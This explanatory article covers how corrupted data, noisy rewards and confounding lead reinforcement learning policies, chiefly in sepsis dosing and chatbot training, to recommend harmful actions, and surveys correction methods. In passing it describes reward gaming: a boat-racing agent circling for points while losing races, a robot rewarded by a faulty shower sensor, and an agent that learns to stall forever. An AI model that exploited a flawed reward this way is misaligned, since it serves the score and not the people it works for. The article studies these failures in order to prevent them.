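# How corrupted data and noisy rewards lead reinforcement learning to recommend harmful actions

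## How a policy learns from records and rewards, and where errors enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do in each situation by trying to increase a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to control robots, play games and train chatbots, and medical researchers have used it to derive treatment advice from hospital records. The reward is the program's only standard of good and bad. When the program learns from stored data alone, those records are also its only evidence about the world. If the reward or the records are wrong, the program can learn actions that score well but hurt people, and its own calculations may not reveal the error.

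### The basic terms, in a system that advises on doses

Doctors often treat sepsis, an infection that has begun to damage the organs, with fluid through a drip and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They vary widely in how much of each they give, and too much fluid can also damage organs. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) modeled this choice as a reinforcement learning problem, with a new decision every four hours.

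The state is a list of numbers describing the patient at the moment of decision, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. The action is the treatment the doctor gives. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the amounts of each of two treatments into five levels (none, and four levels that each hold a quarter of the doses doctors had prescribed), which makes 25 combinations. A reward follows each action. In their set-up, it is zero at every step except the last, when it is positive if the patient lives and negative if the patient dies. A policy, such as the dosing system's advice, is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

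A policy's value is its expected total reward, the sum it would collect from now until the end, averaged over many patients. Suppose survival earns +100 and death −100. In a group where 21% die, the average is 79 − 21 = 58 points. Most algorithms also give less weight to later rewards, say 5% less per step. Over a typical stay of 13 steps, that reduces 58 to about 30, the figure Gottesman and colleagues calculate for the doctors' own policy.

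Single actions have values too. The value of giving a certain dose now is the reward that follows at once plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

In this equation, s is the state, a the action, r the reward, γ the discount (0.95 in the example), and s′ and a′ the next state and action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses it to derive Q-learning, a common family of methods that estimate Q for every action and pick the action with the highest value. Errors spread because each estimate in the equation depends on the next one. A death wrongly entered as a survival therefore raises the estimated value of the decisions that led up to it, including those made days earlier.

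### Where the reward comes from

A program can learn by trial. It takes an action, receives the next state and a reward, adjusts its policy, and repeats this many times. The reward comes from the environment through a sensor, a human supervisor or scoring code. A dosing system that learned this way would have to try doses on patients to see what happens, so researchers look for another way.

Offline reinforcement learning, as Levine and colleagues define it, uses only stored data that an existing policy produced and that stays fixed during training. This existing policy is called the behaviour policy, and in a hospital it amounts to the doctors' habits. Doctors don't record rewards as they treat patients, so the researcher assigns them afterwards by a rule, such as giving plus or minus 100 depending on what the chart contains. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the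 field, the main limitation is that the algorithm cannot find out what would have happened after an action that nobody took.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses human judgements to train a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the state, the model's whole response as the action, and the language model itself as the policy. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model then learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores predicts the choice. If the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%. Training raises the language model's average score, usually with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The reward is therefore a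 prediction of human approval, so a chatbot that advised on doses would be rewarded for answers that the annotators would prefer, whether or not they knew the right dose.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the response with an answer key, which is a reference answer or a set of tests, and typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This suits mathematics and code. It would also suit a question that asks for an infusion rate given the patient's weight and the drug's concentration, but hardly the question of whether the patient should have the drug at all. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the check as an attempt to stop policies from exploiting flaws in a learned reward model. The check can also fail, either because the answer key is wrong or because the checker misjudges a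 response against a correct key, a distinction Zhu and Kang (2026) make in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

### True reward and observed reward

The observed reward is the number the algorithm receives, whatever its source. The true reward is how good the outcome was by the standard that matters, whether or not anyone recorded it.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the distinction between true and observed reward by adding a corruption function to the standard reinforcement learning problem. The function takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward. In most states it may return the true reward unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so that the observed reward there is at its maximum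 whatever the true reward is. Another is a real program trained on a boat-racing game, which got a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

Most reinforcement learning methods allow for some noise in the reward. Everitt and colleagues treat corruption as a harder problem because the observed reward may be wrong on average, and collecting more of it does not help. Random noise, which does not depend on the action, makes actions harder to compare, while systematic reward error favours some actions over others and can make a worse action look better.

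### One stored record, field by field

A stored record has four fields: the situation, the action, the outcome (as a reward) and the next situation. In an invented record for the dosing system, a 70-year-old man has a mean blood pressure of 58 at 08:00. Over the next four hours, he receives half a litre of fluid and a medium dose of vasopressor. The reward is 0 because his stay continues, and at 12:00 his blood pressure is 66.

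The recorded state may leave out something the doctor knew. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, mention an existing heart condition and the events of the past 24 hours as things a clinician would need to know before choosing a vasopressor dose. Some values may also be filled in rather than measured. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a common method, which carries the last reading forward or, if there is none, uses the median for that measurement. The 58 at 08:00 might therefore have been measured hours earlier, during the night. And since algorithms rarely receive a patient's full history, the designer has to decide whether the state should include the last vasopressor dose, the total so far or each dose separately. Gottesman and colleagues noted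 in 2018 that the right choice depends on the clinical problem. A poor choice discards information needed for the decision.

The action field holds the treatment recorded in the chart, which may differ from what the patient received. Pham, Tachinardi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Electronic Clinical Monitoring Systems in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit*, sent a researcher to the bedsides of 27 ventilated children in one American unit to compare ventilator and infusion pump settings with the electronic record. Ventilator settings matched almost perfectly, but for continuous infusions the record matched the pump only about 31% of the time on average. Many mismatches were infusions that appeared either on the pump or in the record, but not both. The sample is small, and the matching rule accepted chart entries up to 24 hours away from the observation, so some mismatches may reflect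 real dose changes in between. Still, a dosing system would learn from these entries. Mismatches are also hard to interpret after the fact. *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support* uses pump data to distinguish discrepancies in which the patient received an unintended dose from those in which only the documentation was wrong.

Processing the data distorts the recorded action further. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) defines the action as the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose within a time step, so ten minutes at a high dose and four hours at the same dose produce the same vasopressor entry. Sorting doses into quarters also hides differences in the top quarter, where a few very large doses share a level with much smaller ones. The action omits other treatments, so if an antibiotic saved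 the man of 70, his survival counts in favor of the fluid and vasopressor he received.

The outcome recorded for a patient depends on the period over which deaths are counted. Gottesman and colleagues in 2018 counted deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care, which came to 21% of their patients. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same database, MIMIC-III, but counts deaths within 48 hours of a patient's last observation, which came to 9.2%. The two groups of patients are not identical, so the definitions may not explain the whole gap. But a patient who dies on day 40 counts as a death under the first rule and would usually count as a survivor under the second, and that label applies to every decision in the patient's stay.

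Errors in recording or processing can also corrupt the reward, as can using a convenient substitute for the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues warned in 2019 that rewarding a system for hitting blood pressure targets could lead it to give excessive vasopressor doses and cause long-term harm. The observed reward would then be the wrong one even if every reading were accurate.

The next situation has all the faults of the situation field, plus one of timing. Doctors make decisions at irregular times, but researchers divide the records into equal time steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* describes the resulting mismatch between the training data and the setting in which the policy must work. A policy fitted to a fixed schedule may adapt poorly when the next decision comes early or late. Averaging readings within a step adds a less obvious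 problem. If the 08:00 figure combines readings from before and after a dose, the recorded "situation" already includes part of the dose's effect.

A dataset can mislead even when every record in it is accurate. Coverage may be poor, with some actions rarely occurring in certain situations. If doctors always treat the sickest patients aggressively, the data contain nothing on what milder treatment would do for them. The data may also be confounded, with an unrecorded or unadjusted factor influencing both the action and the outcome. Severity of illness is the standard example. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so an analysis that doesn't adjust for severity can make treatment look deadly. Records from one hospital may also poorly represent another hospital, or the same hospital a year later. Some training sets include synthetic data as well. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement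 Learning* fills thin parts of its data with patient histories from a generative model, and those histories can be no better than the model that produced them.

Errors can enter language model training in fewer ways. Liu and colleagues explain that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as a separate problem with no next situation. Errors therefore enter mainly through the choice of prompts and responses, the people who compare the responses, and, in RLVR, the answer key and the checker.

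### Three things that go by the name of data contamination

The word "contamination" causes confusion in this literature, because researchers use it for three different faults with different effects.

In the simplest sense, corrupted data are training records that do not come from the process they are meant to describe. The corruption can be accidental, as when an import script reads micrograms as milligrams in a dosing data set, or deliberate, as when someone inserts invented patients. Either kind can change what the policy recommends.

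Benchmark leakage is an error in evaluation. It occurs when test questions or their answers are in the model's training data, so the model scores higher than its ability warrants. Leakage may not make the policy worse, but the score no longer measures how good the policy is.

The remaining sense of "contamination" is used only in experiments on bad data. To measure the damage wrong answers do, researchers train a model on a set in which every answer is supposed to be wrong. If correct answers remain in the set, the model learns from those, and wrong answers look less harmful than they are. Zhu and Kang call this "contamination" and trace it to two causes in one widely discussed data set. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, so the data set's makers labelled the others wrong. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar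 format. The same paper also uses the benchmark-leakage sense when it calls test sets "contamination-free" because they appeared after the model's last update.

### Harmful recommendations and biased policies

A recommendation is harmful if its true outcome is worse than that of an available alternative, on average over patients who look alike at the time of the decision, by a margin that matters to those affected. Because harm is defined by true outcomes, a policy can give harmful recommendations while its observed reward rises.

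A biased policy errs in a consistent direction. It might recommend too little vasopressor for very sick patients, or serve one group of patients worse than another. Bias and harm often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A policy that always doses 1% too low is biased but may hurt nobody, and an unbiased policy can still recommend a dangerous dose for a rare combination of readings.

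A single death or survival does not show whether the system's advice was good. Suppose that 80% of a certain kind of patient survive on dose A and 70% on dose B. The system is right to recommend A, but one in five of the patients who get it will still die, and nobody can observe what B would have done for those same patients. A trial would need roughly 300 patients on each dose to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Advice is even harder to judge in sepsis, because a stay can involve up to 20 decisions with a single outcome at the end. Gottesman and colleagues point out that one can often judge only the whole collection of decisions. Doctors' surprise at the advice does not settle whether it was bad either, since the policy may have found a real pattern that experts did not expect.

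## Random noise and systematic error in the reward

Errors in the reward do not always change what a policy recommends. Their effect depends mainly on how they are distributed across actions and outcomes, and on how much data the learner has.

### When flipped results leave the best action unchanged

Take a reward with two values, 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let p be a treatment's true survival rate. Suppose the records show a fraction a of the deaths as survivals (the false-positive rate) and a fraction b of the survivals as deaths (the false-negative rate). The observed survival rate is then:

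observed rate = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

If a + b is below 1, the observed rate rises with p. If a and b are also the same for every treatment, the treatment with the best true rate also has the best observed rate. The errors shrink the gap between two treatments to 1 − a − b times its true size but cannot reverse it. The table shows the effect on treatment A, with a true survival rate of 0.70, and treatment B, with 0.60.

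| Errors in the records | A's observed rate | B's observed rate | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | A |
| 20% of all results flipped | 0.62 | 0.56 | A |
| 50% of all results flipped | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 60% of all results flipped | 0.46 | 0.48 | B |
| 30% of B's deaths entered as survivals | 0.70 | 0.72 | B |

When 20% of results are flipped, a trial needs more patients to tell two treatments apart. By the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level), it needs about 350 patients per treatment to tell 0.70 from 0.60, but about 1,050 once the flips have changed those rates to 0.62 and 0.56.

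More data does not help in the last row. Suppose patients on B go home sooner, and the hospital never learns of deaths at home. If the records miss more than 25% of B's deaths, B looks better than A, and a larger dataset only makes this wrong ranking look more certain. B also looks better if more than one in seven of A's survivors are recorded as deaths.

The formula covers a two-valued reward and a single decision. With more than two outcomes, an error can favour one treatment even if clerks make it at the same rate for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for full recovery, 0.5 for survival with a disability and 0 for death, and clerks enter 60% of disabled survivors as fully recovered. A treatment after which 60% of patients recover and 40% die has a true value and a recorded value of 0.6. A treatment after which everyone survives with a disability has a true value of 0.5 but a recorded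 value of 0.8. The error is systematic because it inflates the reward for one outcome, which favours the treatment that produces it.

A small constant error in the reward can add up over a series of decisions. For example, a system might get 1 for finishing a task and 0 for each earlier step, with a faulty counter that turns 10% of the zeros into ones. Stalling then earns 0.1 per step on average. With a discount of 0.95, stalling forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2, while finishing at once is worth 1. The system therefore learns never to finish, even though the error rates a and b are the same for every action and sum to only 0.1. The sepsis set-up of Gottesman and colleagues largely avoids this problem because its only non-zero reward comes at the end of the stay.

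### Why picking the highest estimate favours overrated actions

Errors that cancel out in a large dataset may not cancel out in a small one. A learning algorithm estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, which is often too high by chance.

Suppose a system chooses among ten doses. Nine have a true value of 0 and many records, so their estimates have a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.1. The tenth is worse, with a true value of −0.5, and doctors rarely gave it, so its standard error is 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the nine estimates averages about 0.15. The tenth dose's estimate exceeds the highest of the nine about 26% of the time. When it does, it averages about 0.75, although the dose's true value is −0.5.

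With a hundred times as many records, the rare dose's standard error would fall to 0.1 and it would almost never rank first. If there were ten doses this rare beside the nine good ones, a bad dose would rank first about 95% of the time. This can happen even when every record is correct, because chance differences in who survives are enough. Noise in the reward increases the standard errors and makes the problem worse.

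Q-learning builds this effect into training, because each of its estimates depends on the highest estimate in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this systematic overestimation as a main reason reinforcement learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks and similar methods. They also derived conditions under which overestimation should make learning fail.

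If n actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. For the 25 dose combinations in the sepsis example, with errors of up to 10 points on a scale from −100 to +100, this excess is 9.2 points. Q-learning passes 95% of it back to the previous decision, where taking the maximum again adds more. If each of the 13 decisions in a stay has fresh errors of this size, the estimate at the first decision is about 80 points too high. The excess is usually smaller in real tasks because actions differ in value, and errors are less likely to change which estimate is highest when one action is clearly best.

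Overestimation does harm because it raises some values more than others. Actions that lead to poorly documented situations get larger overestimates than actions that lead to well-documented ones, so the policy drifts towards situations about which it has little data. Rarely tried treatments are a particular danger for a system that learns from stored records, because it cannot take an overrated action, see the poor result and lower its estimate, as a system that learns by trial would.

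In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt proposed keeping two separate sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value. If chance makes an action look good in one set, that error does not raise its value in the other. In the ten-dose example, the value of the chosen dose would average about −0.13, compared with about +0.30 from a single set. The true best value is 0, so the double estimate is slightly too low, and van Hasselt notes that his method can underestimate. He also showed that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy and performs well in some settings where ordinary Q-learning does badly. The method corrects the values that the algorithm passes back, but it adds no records of the rare dose, so a system that chose by one set alone would still pick that dose one time in four.

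### A formal model of corrupted rewards

Everitt and colleagues studied what a learner can still achieve when it does not know which of its rewards are systematically wrong. Their model adds a corruption function to the standard reinforcement learning problem. It has a finite set of states and actions, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. They measure performance by regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the environment. Worst-case regret is the largest such loss across all the environments the learner might be in.

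Their main negative result is that if any true reward and any corruption function are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true rewards are reversed, so a state with a true reward of 0.9 in one has 0.1 in the other. The corruption functions differ so that the observed rewards are identical, and the learner therefore acts the same way in both. At each step, its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1, so a gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

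Without further information, the household robot with the faulty sensor has no way to determine whether the false reward is the high one for showering or the one for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, since it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. But it implies that any method that copes with corrupted rewards must assume something about the errors.

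Limiting the number of corrupt states does not ensure that a learner does well. Everitt and colleagues assumed that certain states are known to be safe and that at most a fixed number of the others, q, are corrupt. They also made the environment easy, with no traps, many states with a high true reward, and the option to stay in any state. An ordinary learner can still suffer almost the worst possible regret, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. More surprisingly, so can a learner that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. It cannot check which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state whose observed reward is the strongest evidence of a high true reward, and that state may be corrupt.

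Cross-checking solves the problem when the learner can find out about a state's reward from elsewhere. If the corruption depends on the learner's location, and at most q locations distort what it sees, the learner can determine the true reward from one report from a safe location or a majority vote among more than 2q locations. The household robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value. A hospital could compare its outcomes with a national death register, which would reveal the uncounted deaths at home that made treatment B look good.

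Where no second source exists, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, which chooses at random among the options whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and the environment is easy in the sense above, this loses at most about 0.06 of true reward per step, out of a maximum of 1. They tested it on a small grid with one corrupt square, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four good squares worth 0.9 each, Q-learning averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. Quantilisation with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77, though results varied widely between runs. With only one good square, its true reward fell to 0.05. The method therefore works well only when good options are much more common than corrupt ones. It also deliberately gives up some observed reward,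 which is hard to justify in medicine if the observed reward is right.

In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume instead that similar states have similar true rewards and that corrupt rewards stand out from their neighbours. Their algorithm needs a measure of distance between states. It finds pairs of states whose rewards differ by more than their distance allows, and ranks states by how badly they break this rule. It then removes states one by one, starting with the worst, until no such pairs remain, and gives each removed state the lowest reward consistent with the remaining states.

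In two small grid environments, a standard algorithm trained on the corrupted rewards had an average true reward of 48, although its observed reward was 73. With the detection step, the true reward was 64, the same as with clean rewards, but training took about twice as many episodes. Real effects can also be abrupt. A drug that works only above a certain dose produces a jump in survival between two similar doses, and the detection step could wrongly flag that jump as corruption.

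### Correcting noisy rewards

If the error rates are known, it is possible to undo their effect on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward whose average equals the true one. For a reward of 1 or 0, with a and b as before:

surrogate for a recorded success = (1 − a) / (1 − a − b)

surrogate for a recorded failure = −a / (1 − a − b)

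When 20% of results are flipped, the corrected reward is 1.33 for a recorded survival and −0.33 for a recorded death. Treatment A has 62% recorded survivals, so its average reward is 0.62 × 1.33 − 0.38 × 0.33 = 0.70, which is its true survival rate.

For a single decision with two outcomes, this correction shifts and stretches all the averages in the same way, so it does not change which treatment looks better as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b is above 1, the noise reverses the ranking and the correction restores it. The correction matters more in tasks with many steps. In the stalling example, it turns a recorded 0 into −0.11, so stalling earns nothing on average and finishing is again the better choice.

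When there are more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded reward for each true reward. They multiply the list of true reward levels by the inverse of this matrix to get the value that replaces each recorded reward. In the disability example, a recorded disability counts as −0.25 rather than 0.5. The treatment that leaves everyone disabled then averages 0.4 × (−0.25) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.5, the correct value.

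Correcting the reward makes it vary more, so learning requires more data. For two-valued rewards, the upper bound that Wang and colleagues prove on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b)², where a and b are the error rates for the two values. The factor is about 2.8 when both error rates are 20%, and 100 when both are 45%. When both are 50%, the formula divides by zero because the records contain no information about the outcome.

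In practice the error rates are rarely known. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting many rewards for the same state and action, taking the most common one as the truth, and counting how often the others occur. This works only if the true reward is always the same. Otherwise, a treatment that saves 62% of patients, with perfect records, has the same recorded survival rate as one that saves 70% with a fifth of the results flipped. Patients who look alike and get the same dose often have different outcomes, so a hospital would have to find its error rates another way, such as by auditing a sample of charts. The method also assumes that the error rates do not depend on the state or action, so a single confusion matrix cannot correct records in which deaths are missing mainly among patients on treatment B.

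Wang and colleagues tested the correction on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole and earns +1 per step for up to 200 steps. The noise changed some of these rewards to −1. If 70% of them change, each step is worth −0.4 on average, so an agent maximizes observed reward by letting the pole fall quickly. At a noise level of 0.7, one common algorithm scored about 12 without the correction, 195 when the correction used known error rates and 191 when it used estimated ones. Results on Atari video games were less consistent. At a noise level of 0.3, the correction with estimated error rates raised scores by 81% on average across five games, but the score in one of them, Seaquest, fell from 409 to 262. Most of these results come from only three training runs per game.

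The surrogate reward depends only on the recorded reward. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, also use the state, action and next state. They divide the range of rewards into intervals and train a neural network to predict from these inputs how likely the recorded reward is to fall in each interval. They take the most likely interval as the estimate of the true reward. A more general version trains several networks with different numbers of intervals and chooses among them by how well they fit, so it needs no advance knowledge of the noise.

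This approach also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the action except through the true reward, and that the correct interval is the most common one. It has a serious problem when the state, action and next state don't determine the outcome. In the example with 20% of results flipped, the records show survival for 62% of patients on A and 56% on B. If nothing else in the data reveals who lived, "survival" is the most likely value for both treatments. The method would then score both as 1 and erase the difference between them.

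Chen and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots with different amounts of noise. It had the best score, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. Those tests used the kind of noise that the method models. With other kinds of noise the advantage was smaller, at 10 of 12 settings against 7, according to the paper's 2024 preprint. Wang and colleagues' correction did worse than no correction on two of the robots, even with the exact error rates. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the correction does not take the situation into account and relies on a scaling factor that is hard to set.

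In one of the preprint's experiments, a standard algorithm controlling a simulated hopping robot scored higher with random noise added to the rewards (about 2,700) than with clean rewards (about 2,120). The preprint suggests that mild noise makes the algorithm explore more, and Wang and colleagues offer a similar guess for some of their own results. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

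### Reward errors that do no harm, or help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show another way in which a wrong reward can help, and it has nothing to do with random exploration. They study policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. These methods raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average and lower the probability of the rest. In the simplest case, the push on an output is:

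push = probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

A likely output therefore gets a stronger push than an unlikely one with a slightly better reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all others have −1. The model initially gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre answer 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. The push on the mediocre answer is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the push on the best answer is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The model moves towards the mediocre answer, its average reward climbs towards 0.8, and the best answer becomes rarer. Training then almost stops. If a faulty reward gives the mediocre answer −1 instead, only the best answer scores above average, and the model moves towards it from the start.

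Shang and colleagues use this reasoning to sort reward errors by their effect on true reward during training:

- An error is harmful if a bad output gets the highest score, since the model then learns to produce it. A middling score for a bad output can also do harm if that output is more likely than the best one, because training may stall on it.
- An error is usually harmless if the output's score stays below the model's initial average, provided the output is not the best one. Errors on outputs that the model almost never produces also matter little.
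- An error can help if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that the model produces more often than the best one.

Q-learning can choose a dangerous action that was rarely tried, as in the ten-dose example, because it compares estimates and can jump to an action with hardly any records behind it. Policy gradient is less exposed to errors on unlikely outputs because it starts from what the model already does and changes the probabilities of rare outputs slowly. However, the guarantee for rare outputs covers only a fixed amount of training. The probability below which an output counts as rare shrinks exponentially as training continues, so an error that has no effect early on may matter later.

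The proof that errors can help is narrower than the headline claim. It shows that an accurate reward can delay training by any amount if the best output is unlikely enough at the start, but it guarantees only a modest relative delay. If p is the starting probability of the best output, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the accurate reward and at most on the order of 1/p with the faulty one. Ignoring constants, when p is one in a million, the proof guarantees only that training takes about three times as long with the accurate reward, though the real delay may be longer. The analysis also assumes a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exactly calculated updates, none of which holds when people train a language model.

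To test the theory in practice, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy to ignore mistakes that, under their theory, are unlikely to do harm. The adjusted measure was usually better than the original at predicting which reward models would lead to good results, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The "true" reward in these tests came from yet another reward model, so the tests measured agreement with that model, not with people. The results give the theory some support but do not provide a reliable way to tell in advance which errors are harmless.

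A further experiment tested partial credit by training a small model to follow two formatting instructions at once. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. The exceptions included cases where partial credit taught the model both instructions and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

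A low score for mediocre answers helps only if the model sometimes produces a better one. If it almost never does, an all-or-nothing reward gives it nothing to learn from. Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching to an all-or-nothing reward later gave better results. A dosing system is even more limited. If doctors never tried the best dose, recording survivors of a mediocre dose as deaths will not lead the system to the best one, and may push it towards a worse dose instead.

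## Unrepresentative records: untried actions and hidden causes

Correcting the reward does not help when the records leave out a treatment (poor coverage) or the reason doctors chose it (confounding). Sepsis researchers have encountered both problems.

### From patient charts to a table of states and doses

Most sepsis studies use the set-up already described, with four-hour steps, 25 dose combinations and a reward that depends on survival. Gottesman and colleagues applied it in 2018 to 19,275 intensive-care patients with 47 measurements each. To keep the calculations manageable, researchers often use k-means clustering to group similar sets of measurements, and treat each group as a single state. For each state and dose, the algorithm counts how often each state came next. It uses these counts to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

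With 750 states and 25 dose combinations, there are 18,750 state-action pairs. The dataset holds about 250,000 decisions (13 per patient), an average of about 13 per pair. Doctors don't spread their choices evenly, so many pairs have only a few records or none.

The way measurements are grouped into states also affects the advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the measurements into 100 states and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the learning algorithm were the same. With 200 states, agreement with the first policy fell to 14%. Two policies that chose evenly and at random among 25 combinations would agree 4% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be between doses with nearly equal estimated values, where the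 choice matters little. Still, a doctor who followed the advice would often give a different dose because the clustering started from a different random point.

### Treatments that nobody tried

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores, which measure organ failure. This makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat most of these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the records contain many poor outcomes from aggressive treatment and very few outcomes of any kind from minimal treatment.

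Suppose 60% of the sickest patients die under aggressive treatment. If survival scores +100 and death −100, the treatment averages −20. If the records include none of these patients going untreated, an algorithm that starts every estimate at 0 leaves "no treatment" at 0 and ranks it first. A neural network instead extrapolates from similar cases, but the most similar untreated patients are probably less ill, and most of them survived. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) cites work showing that algorithms trained on stored data can overestimate the value of unseen actions even when the records come from an optimal policy.

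An earlier sepsis study found the same tendency not to treat severe cases and attributed it to the small number of such patients in the data. Riachi and colleagues agree instead with Gottesman's group, who attributed it to the lack of severe patients who went untreated. Collecting more data would not fill this gap if doctors also treated all the new severe patients, because the larger dataset would still contain no cases where they withheld treatment. The earlier study's reward made the problem worse by penalising high SOFA scores, which lowered the apparent value of any treatment given mainly to very ill patients.

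A short list of actions can cause the opposite error. When Gottesman and colleagues let the algorithm decide only whether to intubate a patient (insert a breathing tube for mechanical ventilation), it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. Their explanation was that the algorithm had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to the list. Another possible cause is that intubated patients also received other treatments, and the algorithm attributed the effects of those treatments to intubation.

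### When the records leave out severity

Suppose a treatment reduces deaths from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. It helps both groups, but doctors give it mostly to patients with severe cases. Of 100 treated patients, 90 have severe cases, compared with only 10 of 100 untreated patients.

Among the treated patients, 40% of the 90 severe cases and 5% of the 10 mild ones die, for a total of 36.5 deaths per 100 patients. Among the untreated, 60% of the 10 severe cases and 10% of the 90 mild ones die, or 15 per 100. If the records omit severity, treatment appears to more than double the risk of death.

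A learned policy would therefore treat nobody, with an expected death rate of 15%. In fact, 35% of the 200 patients would die, compared with about 26% under the doctors' own choices and 22.5% if everyone were treated. More records of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

A rough measure of severity may not fix this. The table shows what the records would contain if each patient's severity label were right 80% or 95% of the time.

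| Severity in the records | Deaths with treatment | Deaths without | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | 36.5% | 15.0% | No treatment |
| Label 80% accurate, marked severe | 39.1% | 25.4% | No treatment |
| Label 80% accurate, marked mild | 29.2% | 11.4% | No treatment |
| Label 95% accurate, marked severe | 39.8% | 43.9% | Treatment |
| Label 95% accurate, marked mild | 16.3% | 10.3% | No treatment |
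| True severity, severe | 40.0% | 60.0% | Treatment |
| True severity, mild | 5.0% | 10.0% | Treatment |

With the 95% label, the policy would still withhold treatment from patients marked as mild. Nearly all of the few severe patients mislabeled as mild received the treatment, and their deaths make the treatment look worse.

Confounding can also make a treatment look too good. When doctors stop treatment because a patient is dying, the records show a low dose followed by a death. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the data include every confounder, so researchers have to rely on medical knowledge. Even when the data include a measurement, grouping the data into states may discard it.

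*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) looked for this bias in 21,189 intensive-care stays. If a state mixes sicker and healthier patients, the healthier ones tend to get less treatment and survive more often, so the algorithm recommends less treatment for everyone in that state. With ordinary clustering, patients in septic shock (a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) often shared a state with patients not in shock. Doctors gave the two groups clearly different vasopressor doses, so they must have used information that the state did not contain.

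To reduce the mixing, Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the measurements that correlated most strongly with treatment, clinical condition and survival, and then clustered the patients again. They also included the fluids and vasopressors given over the previous 12 hours, because two patients with the same readings can be in very different condition if only one has been treated. In the new states, patients with and without shock received similar doses. This check is useful, but it can't detect a factor that doctors saw at the bedside and nobody entered in the chart.

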